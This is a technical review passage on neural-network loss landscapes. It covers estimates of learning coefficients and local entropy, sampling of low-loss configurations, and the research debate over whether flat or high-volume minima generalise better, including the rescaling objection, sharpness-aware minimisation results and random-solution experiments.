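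Exact learning coefficients are not available for ordinary networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finds the exact coefficient, but only for polynomials in two variables. Lau and colleagues estimated coefficients of about 1,000 for a digit classifier with 1.9 million weights. The estimates were lower after training with Entropy-SGD than after ordinary SGD, as expected from the local-entropy objective. The absolute values may be too low, because each run had only 400 steps with η = 10^-5 and γ = 100, and at these settings a direction along which the loss barely changes takes about 2,000 steps to settle.

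### Language models

In 2023, Lau and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 3.4 million weights. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, cite later applications to language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a reward model with 9 billion. They also examine whether samples at this scale are still close enough to the trained network to describe it.

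The experiment measured how well Pythia-1B, which has a billion weights, closes nested brackets. With standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. A confining term strong enough to prevent this almost entirely determined the samples. Both problems follow from the formulas above. At γ = 100, a weight that the loss doesn't constrain spreads by about 0.1, five times the size of a weight of 0.02. A much larger γ suppresses the contributions of all but the steepest directions.

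Ji and colleagues randomly changed the weights of one component at a time and kept only the changes that shifted the network's predictions by a KL divergence of at most 0.02 nats. They did this for all 144 components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) at 154 stages of training. When the changes were 2.5 per cent of the typical weight size, nearly all stayed within this limit, and the average rise in loss matched a quadratic approximation to within 0.04 per cent.

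In this region the estimate is a count of curvatures, as in the table above, and the count never levelled off. At the upper end of the range examined, lowering the temperature by a factor of 100 raised the count about 16-fold, because the curvatures form a continuous range with no gap between large and small ones. The theoretical coefficient is the value at which the estimate stops growing, so these numbers are not strictly coefficients, but they can still be useful for comparisons. A related estimate ranked the components in much the same order as switching each one off did, with a rank correlation of 0.64, but on brackets in natural text the correlation fell to 0.16.

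### Overlaps between sampled solutions

Zambon and colleagues, who searched for paths between solutions, also sampled a network's low-loss configurations and measured the overlaps between them. The network was a committee machine with 1,000 real-valued weights and 50 hidden ReLUs, trained on random patterns. Their sampler, hybrid Monte Carlo, gives the weights random velocities and lets them move like a particle rolling over the loss surface. It then accepts or rejects the end point based on the change in total energy. This allows much longer moves than random changes to the weights do.

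Comparing overlaps within one run with overlaps between runs from different starting points tests whether the sampler has reached equilibrium. If the sampler explores the whole region, the two distributions agree. At α = 1.8, about the highest density at which gradient descent still fits all the patterns, they did not agree at low temperature. Overlaps were close to 1 within a run but about 0.63 between runs. The runs were trapped, so their averages describe only the neighbourhoods of their starting points.

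At a temperature a thousand times higher, both distributions peaked near 0.6, but the network made errors in this range, so most of these configurations weren't solutions. At α = 0.2, the distributions agreed at every temperature tested.

The samples also missed the central part of the low-loss region. Zambon and colleagues found it by gradually pulling together five coupled copies. The end points of separate searches overlapped by about 0.90 with one another, but only by about 0.58 with the configurations the sampler visited at the higher temperature. Most of the volume lies away from the centre, so a sampler without a coupling term almost never reaches it. For the same reason, a histogram of overlaps covers only the part of an entropy curve close to its peak.

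### Counting configurations by their loss

The density of states is the number of configurations at each value of the loss, as in the Wang-Landau counts of binary networks by Mele and colleagues in the previous section. The average loss at any temperature can be calculated from one such count, because multiplying the count at each loss by the Boltzmann factor gives the relative probability of that loss. Adding up the counts below a given loss gives the equivalent of V(ε) for the whole space of weights, whereas the local learning coefficient describes the neighbourhood of one solution.

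The density of states contains no information about distance. The ten-weight network used earlier to explain the Boltzmann distribution has 24 solutions and 1,000 configurations with one error. Its density of states is the same whether the 24 solutions are neighbours or are scattered across the cube.

The algorithm can handle much larger networks than this, but slowly, as the long runs by Pakman and colleagues showed. Its main risk is that it may never find a rare group of configurations and so omit them from the count without warning.

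### Measuring the volume at each distance

One recent study does scan the distance from a trained network with real-valued weights. Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, consider all configurations at a fixed distance r from w* and calculate

(1/N) ln ⟨exp(-100 L(w))⟩

where the average runs over all directions and L includes a small penalty on large weights. Since they average over directions, the growth of the sphere with r drops out, as it does when one divides by the volume of all configurations at that distance. Repeating the calculation for many values of r gives a curve like the Franz-Parisi entropy, with a trained network as the reference.

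Rays in uniformly chosen directions would mostly miss the low-loss ones. Bae and Jeong instead use sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a population of samples in stages from an easy distribution to the one of interest, reweighting the samples at each stage. For a perceptron, they compared the method's entropy estimates with the theoretical values from a replica calculation.

The networks had two hidden layers and about 2,500 weights, and each had learned to classify 512 training examples without error. Bae and Jeong varied how thoroughly the two classes were mixed. They measured mixing by how often an example's nearest neighbours had a different label. They ran one set of tests on points in a square and another on images of handwritten digits.

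With more thorough mixing, the entropy fell more steeply close to the trained network. Farther out, the slope was shallow and almost the same for all the data sets. Randomly changing some of the digit labels strengthened the effect. The curvature at w* would not indicate the distance at which the difference between data sets ends.

The curve is a much softer measure than a count of solutions. L is an average over 512 examples, so an example whose loss rises from 0 to 1 lowers a configuration's statistical weight by only 18 per cent. A network that gives both classes equal probability for every example has a statistical weight of e^-69, which lowers the entropy by 0.027 per parameter over the network's 2,545 parameters. A configuration can therefore make several errors and still count almost fully, and the curve cannot show whether the perfect solutions among these configurations are isolated.

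## Does a dense neighbourhood mean better generalisation?

Chaudhari and colleagues built Entropy-SGD on the idea that networks in wide valleys do better on new data than networks in narrow ones. Testing this idea requires a definition of a wide or flat valley, and different definitions can rank the same two solutions in opposite orders.

### Local entropy and curvature

In a network with many weights, the curvatures λ_i at a minimum are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each one adds a logarithm to the local entropy, as in the earlier one-weight example. With training loss L_0 at the minimum,

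F = constant - βL_0 - ½ Σ ln(βλ_i + γ)

For minima with equal loss, only the last term differs. The table shows this term for three minima of a two-weight network with β = 1.

| Curvatures | Sum | Product | Local entropy, γ = 1 | Local entropy, γ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | -0.69 | -0.0001 |
| 0.01 and 100 | 100.01 | 1 | -2.31 | -0.005 |
| 0.0001 and 100 | 100.0001 | 0.01 | -2.31 | 1.96 |

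The first two minima have the same determinant (the product of the curvatures), so the region where the loss stays below a given small value has the same area around both. At γ = 1, however, the integral is five times as large for the first, because the distance term confines the weights to about one unit. A curvature of 0.01 then leaves only 1.4 times as much room as a curvature of 1, instead of ten times as much, which is too little to make up for the second minimum's narrow direction.

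The first and third minima swap order in flatness at γ ≈ 0.01, so which one is flatter depends on the distance from the minimum at which flatness is measured.

Trained networks can have such uneven minima. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) found in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* that gradient descent on small regression problems often ends in long channels. Along a channel, the output weights of two hidden units grow towards plus and minus infinity while the loss falls extremely slowly. The largest curvature is higher than at an ordinary minimum and the smallest is lower, so a channel is sharper in some directions and flatter in others, at about the same loss.

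Josz (2025), in *On the geometry of flat minima*, notes that researchers have no agreed definition of flatness, and that curvature may not exist at a minimum. For example, the loss (w_2 ReLU(w_1) + w_3 - 1)² has minima wherever w_1 = 0 and w_3 = 1, and the curvature there in the direction of w_1 is 2w_2² on one side and zero on the other. Local entropy is still defined at these minima because it only requires an integral. Josz defines flatness by the largest change in the loss within a small distance.

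### Why dense regions might generalise better

Almost by definition, a solution in a dense region still performs well on the training examples after most small changes to its weights. This alone doesn't show that it will perform well on new examples, but researchers have offered three arguments for that further step.

One goes through the inputs. The first layer multiplies its weights W_1 by the input x, so a small change in these weights affects the rest of the network much like a small change in the input. For an output f that depends on x only through W_1 x,

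|∇_x f| ≤ (‖W_1‖ / |x|) × |∇_(W_1) f|

where ‖W_1‖ is the most that the first layer can stretch an input. If the network fits its training data exactly and the loss is half the squared error, the sum of the curvatures equals the average squared gradient of the output with respect to the weights. A small sum therefore limits how strongly the output reacts to changes in the training inputs. With ‖W_1‖ = 2, inputs of length 10 and a sum of 25, the typical (root-mean-square) input gradient is at most 1.

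*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) proves a version of this and derives an error bound from it. The bound assumes that new inputs lie close to training inputs, which is doubtful for photographs. It also uses the sum of the curvatures, so high local entropy doesn't guarantee a good bound. The third minimum in the table has the highest local entropy at γ = 0.0001, but its curvatures sum to 100.

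Another argument concerns description length. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) explain in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that the weights of a flat minimum need less precision. If a weight lies between -1 and 1 and may be off by 0.1, it has ten distinguishable values and takes about 3.3 bits to store. If it may be off by only 0.001, it takes about 10 bits. Few networks have short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of them fits a large training set by luck and then fails on new data.

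The last argument uses the volume of solutions, measured as the probability p that random weights fit all n training examples. Finding a solution takes about 1/p random draws, which is like choosing among 1/p candidates. Pakman and colleagues describe how standard learning theory then limits the error rate on new data to roughly ln(1/p)/n. With 1,000 examples and p = e^-50, the limit is 5 per cent. If random networks matched each yes-or-no label only half the time, independently, p would be 2^-n and the limit would be 69 per cent, which is worse than guessing. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) proves a bound of this kind without assuming that a teacher network produced the labels.

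But p counts all solutions, wherever they are. In the binary perceptron, the dense regions contain an exponentially small share of the solutions, so their total volume can't explain why references in them make fewer errors than typical solutions when a teacher supplies the labels. Conversely, a function's large volume could consist of many small, separate regions.

Pakman and colleagues consider volume a consequence of a more basic bias towards simple functions. Random weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones, so simple functions take up more of the weight space. Whether these functions generalise well depends on the task.

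### The rescaling objection

Laurent Dinh, Razvan Pascanu, Samy Bengio and Yoshua Bengio published the best-known objection in 2017. In a ReLU network, one can multiply one layer's weights by a positive number and divide the next layer's by the same number, adjusting any biases accordingly. This changes distances and curvatures while leaving every output the same.

The smallest example is a network with one hidden unit that computes a × ReLU(wx). With one training example, whose input and target are both 1, the loss for positive w is ½(aw - 1)². Wherever aw = 1, the loss has zero curvature in one direction and curvature a² + w² in the perpendicular direction. The last column uses the quadratic approximation with β = γ = 1.

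| w | a | Output for input 3 | Largest curvature | Local entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | -0.55 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 3 | 100 | -2.31 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 3 | 10,000 | -4.61 |

The three networks give the same output for every input, so they have the same test error. Huang and Deng write that local entropy resolves the ambiguity of curvature, but local entropy also changes in this example. Changing a weight by 0.1 adds the same amount to the distance term |w - w′|², whether the weight is 100 or 0.01.

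Volume without a distance term is somewhat less sensitive to rescaling. In the example, rescaling stretches one axis and shrinks the other by the same factor, which leaves areas unchanged, as Fan and his colleagues point out for a similar case. But volumes do change if the layers have different numbers of weights. Doubling 1,000 weights and halving 100, for instance, multiplies every volume by 2^900. Fan and his colleagues reduce this problem in their measurements by scaling each random direction to the size of the weights it changes.

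The objection shows that good generalisation doesn't require flatness in the raw weights, because one can make any good ReLU network as sharp as one likes. In the example, however, one can't make the network arbitrarily flat, because a² + w² is at least 2 whenever aw = 1. One could therefore compare functions by their flattest versions.

This problem doesn't arise with binary weights. Swapping two hidden units, or flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a threshold unit, moves a configuration to another corner of the cube, with the same number of solutions at each distance as before.

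### Removing the symmetries first

A more systematic reply is to put every network into a standard form before measuring. In *Deep Networks on Toroids*, Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022) start with the first layer and rescale each hidden unit's incoming weights to length 1. They multiply the unit's outgoing weights by the original length, so the function doesn't change. They rescale the last layer to a fixed overall length. This turns all three networks in the table into the first one. To compare two networks, they also reorder the hidden units of one to match the other as closely as possible.

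They then compared solutions from three sources: ordinary SGD, Replicated-SGD, which looks for flat regions, and SGD from a starting point designed to cause overfitting. All the solutions had zero or near-zero training error. In fully connected and convolutional networks, on real and artificial data, the flatter solutions generalised better. They were also closer to one another, and the shortest paths between them crossed lower barriers.

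This answers the objection that the correlation comes only from rescaling, but some of the original difficulty remains. The procedure ignores biases and the parameters of batch normalisation (a step that standardises the signals within a network). The standard form is also one of several possible choices, as Pittorino and colleagues acknowledge, and another would give different distances. Because the three groups of solutions come from different training procedures, the correlation could also reflect some other difference between those procedures.

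Miyagawa treats all rescaled versions of a network as a single point and defines flatness as the sum of the curvatures in the reduced space. If SGD with batch size B and step size η is stable at a solution that fits the data exactly, this sum is at most

2B/η

For B = 5 and η = 0.1, the limit is 100. Larger batches allow sharper solutions, which is consistent with the older observation that large-batch training finds them.

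Miyagawa checked the formula on a trained network with ten hidden units and 25 examples, using 27 combinations of batch size and step size. The solution was stable for 11 of them, and all 11 satisfied the limit, as the theorem guarantees. This confirms the calculation but doesn't test whether flatness predicts accuracy.

The theory requires a squared loss and an exact fit, while most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy. It also doesn't specify how to measure lengths in the reduced space. The bound guarantees a smooth function when curvature is low, but high curvature doesn't rule out a smooth function.

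### The same data and more data

Fan and colleagues compared minima in two ways and got opposite results. They measured the region around each trained network where the training loss stays below 0.1, using the lengths of 500 rays from the network. Rays underestimate volumes, but the differences were large, and for the digit images, average and minimum ray lengths mostly gave the same ranking.

On a fixed training set, networks surrounded by larger regions generalised better. Sharpness-aware minimisation gave larger regions and modestly higher test accuracy than ordinary training, and so did smaller batches. Adding mislabelled images to the training set produced networks that still fitted the correctly labelled images but generalised worse and had smaller regions around them. The regions were smaller even when the mislabelled images amounted to only 3 per cent of the original set.

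When the extra labels are correct, however, the more accurate networks can have smaller regions around them. One group of networks trained on 60 digit images and reached a test accuracy of about 67 per cent, while another trained on all 60,000 and reached about 98 per cent. Both groups fitted the 60 images, but the regions around the second group were much smaller when measured by the loss on those 60 images alone.

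Gradient descent on 60 images never finds these better networks, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the small volume of the regions around them. As the training data grows, the large regions shrink faster than the region around the better network, which eventually becomes the largest. For a fully connected network trained on digits, the length of the longest ray was roughly proportional to the number of training images raised to the power -0.18, so using a thousand times as many images shortened it to 28 per cent of its original length.

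This is a clear counterexample to the claim that, of all the solutions for a given data set, the flattest generalise best. It is weaker evidence against using flatness to choose among the solutions training can find. The better networks get their accuracy from 59,940 extra training images, and nobody could have found those networks by looking for sharp minima with only the other 60 images. Most sharp minima probably generalise badly, as the experiment with wrong labels suggests.

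### Sharper networks with higher accuracy

A stronger challenge comes from experiments that keep the data set fixed and use measures of sharpness that layer rescaling doesn't affect. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs in six ways, each with the same ten sets of starting weights and the same order of the data. The last column gives relative flatness, for which, despite its name, higher values mean sharper minima. Training accuracy is the test accuracy plus the reported gap between the two.

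| Training | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.0% | 100% | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 100% | 60 |
| Sharpness-aware (SAM) | 79.4% | 100% | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 100% | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 99.0% | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 97.7% | 4,971 |

Weight decay penalises large weights, and augmentation randomly rotates and crops the training images. The most accurate networks are by far the sharpest. Even sharpness-aware minimisation, which is designed to find flat regions, doubled the sharpness by this measure while raising accuracy by seven points.

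The training accuracies suggest a simpler explanation for part of this. With two classes, the curvature of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the network's output is p(1 - p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct class, so it approaches zero as p approaches 1. Lowering p from 99.99 to 98.5 per cent multiplies this curvature by 148, and the sharpness in the first and last rows differs by a factor of 144. A network that is extremely confident about its training images therefore looks flat whether or not it generalises. The augmented networks fit the training images less closely, so the comparison doesn't separate sharpness from training loss.

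This explanation is less certain for the first four rows, where the training accuracy is the same. But training losses can still differ when every image is classified correctly, and weight decay alone raised the sharpness without improving accuracy. A further test compared 240 minima. Among networks trained without these aids, flatter minima had smaller gaps between training and test accuracy. Networks trained with augmentation and SAM showed no such relation. The sign of the correlation can therefore depend on whether the networks being compared were trained with the same method or with different ones.

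A smaller experiment shows how the task affects sharpness. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two circles, one inside the other, and moved the circles closer together in steps. The network classified all training and test points correctly every time, but its minimum became sharper. This makes sense because a narrower gap leaves less room for the decision boundary to move. Random labels made the minima much sharper still, and those networks generalised poorly. The same sharpness may therefore be unavoidable in one task and a sign of memorisation in another.

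### The high-entropy advantage

Some studies measure how well the most common solutions generalise, without measuring the surroundings of any single one. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) found that the most common solutions had very high test accuracy in a small network trained to separate two spirals of points. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to four kinds of task. It used Wang-Landau sampling to estimate the volume of weight space for each combination of training loss and test performance, then compared the typical test performance at a given training loss with that of networks trained by SGD to the same loss.

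| Task | Training examples | Parameters | Typical networks compared with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two spirals | 40 | 109 or more | Better in all eight comparisons |
| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | Much lower test loss |
| Handwritten digits | 250 | 362 | Generally better |
| Band gaps of polymers | About 450 | 38,501 | Slightly better or equal |

Yang and colleagues call this the high-entropy advantage. If it holds widely, good solutions are so common that almost any training method should find one, and good generalisation could be explained without assuming that SGD favours such solutions.

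The advantage shrinks as networks get wider. In a regression version of the spiral task with 250 training points, it fell with each increase in width from 30 to 1,000 and was gone at 1,000, where the network had more than a million parameters. The other tasks showed the same trend. The baseline in this test was Adam, because SGD did much worse. Practical networks are usually far wider than those with the largest advantage.

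The volumes also depend on the allowed range of the weights. To keep the total volume finite, the researchers confined each weight to within 2/√W of zero, where W is the network's width. They report that other reasonable ranges gave qualitatively similar results. But limiting the weights mildly favours simpler functions, so "typical" here means typical among networks with moderate weights.

### Drawing networks at random

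The most direct test, called Guess and Check, is to draw random weights until a network fits the training data. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues used it to argue that random solutions generalise about as well as those SGD finds.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the agreement to a poor choice of starting weights. For each method, they collected 2,000 small convolutional networks that correctly classified 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights drawn uniformly between -1 and 1, as in the earlier study, test accuracy was 83.6 per cent for SGD and 82.8 per cent for random drawing. With a standard, smaller scale, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3 per cent.

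The scale of the weights doesn't affect random drawing, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't change its classifications. It matters for SGD because large weights produce large outputs. As soon as the network classifies all the images correctly, the loss is almost zero and the gradient vanishes, so training stops with the images still close to the decision boundary.

Widening the network improved the accuracy of SGD solutions but not of random ones. Adding layers lowered the accuracy of random solutions and either lowered or did not improve that of SGD solutions. Peleg and Hein also trained random solutions further with SGD, which improved nearly all of them. Among networks that fit 16 images, those that generalise best are therefore rare, and SGD tends to find them.

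Tests that rely on random drawing stop at 32 images, because guessing 32 yes-or-no labels by coin flips would take about four billion attempts. Pakman and colleagues went further with their Wang-Landau counts of binary networks. The table repeats the test accuracies (in per cent) given earlier for their basic network on MNIST digits and adds results for 30 images and for small batches.

| Training images | Most common among solutions | Small batches | Full batch |
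|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 55.9 | 58.7 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 78.3 | 83.2 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 88.5 |

The advantage of small-batch training falls from 27 percentage points to 7. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient training matters most when data are scarce, and that this reconciles Peleg and Hein's random draws with the high-entropy advantage.

This is only partly convincing. Any gap in percentage points tends to shrink as accuracies approach 100. Typical solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, but on Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The amount of data also can't explain why Yang and colleagues found an advantage for typical solutions with 250 digit images, while Pakman and colleagues found a clear disadvantage with 300. Network size is a plausible explanation, because the advantage fades with width,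 and Yang and colleagues' network had 362 real-valued parameters while Pakman and colleagues' had almost 76,000 binary ones.

Theory exists mainly for simpler models. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) that random solutions to matrix factorisation, where a product of matrices has to reproduce given data, generalise better as depth increases, but not as width increases. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) gives an upper limit on how many examples random solutions need to generalise. In deep linear networks, 1,000 random draws with a training loss below 0.01 were consistent with this limit. The result for depth conflicts with what Peleg and Hein saw with a few images, so the effect of depth probably depends on the task.

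### Correlation and cause

In their 2020 comparison of training methods, Pittorino and colleagues concluded that local entropy is a good predictor of generalisation. This does not show that local entropy causes better generalisation. Rescaling a ReLU network changes the raw neighbourhood but not the function, so the test error stays the same. The neighbourhood can therefore affect accuracy only by influencing which function training selects.

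Methods that seek flat regions affect this selection. Their gains over good baselines are mostly modest, and they also change properties other than flatness. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, sharpness-aware minimisation improved accuracy but found sharper minima, according to a measure unaffected by rescaling, so flatness in that sense does not explain the improvement.

A large margin could cause both flatness and good generalisation, because it makes a network robust to changes in its inputs as well as its weights. In the binary perceptron, large-margin solutions lie in the dense regions, and Peleg and Hein found that wider networks trained by SGD had both larger margins and higher accuracy. If the margin is a common cause, flatness would correlate with generalisation when it reflects the margin, but not when it comes from, for example, rescaling or an extremely low training loss.

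Grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later starts to generalise, can help test whether flatness causes generalisation. Mason-Williams and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Han and colleagues in which preventing the network from becoming flatter during training hindered the move from memorisation to generalisation. The experiment intervened on flatness, but it may also have prevented other useful changes. Fan and colleagues observed the opposite association in networks learning arithmetic modulo 97. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss hardly changed and test accuracy rose sharply, while the low-loss region around the network steadily shrank. They suggest that the final network implements a simple rule for the task, and that a simple rule can require precise weights.
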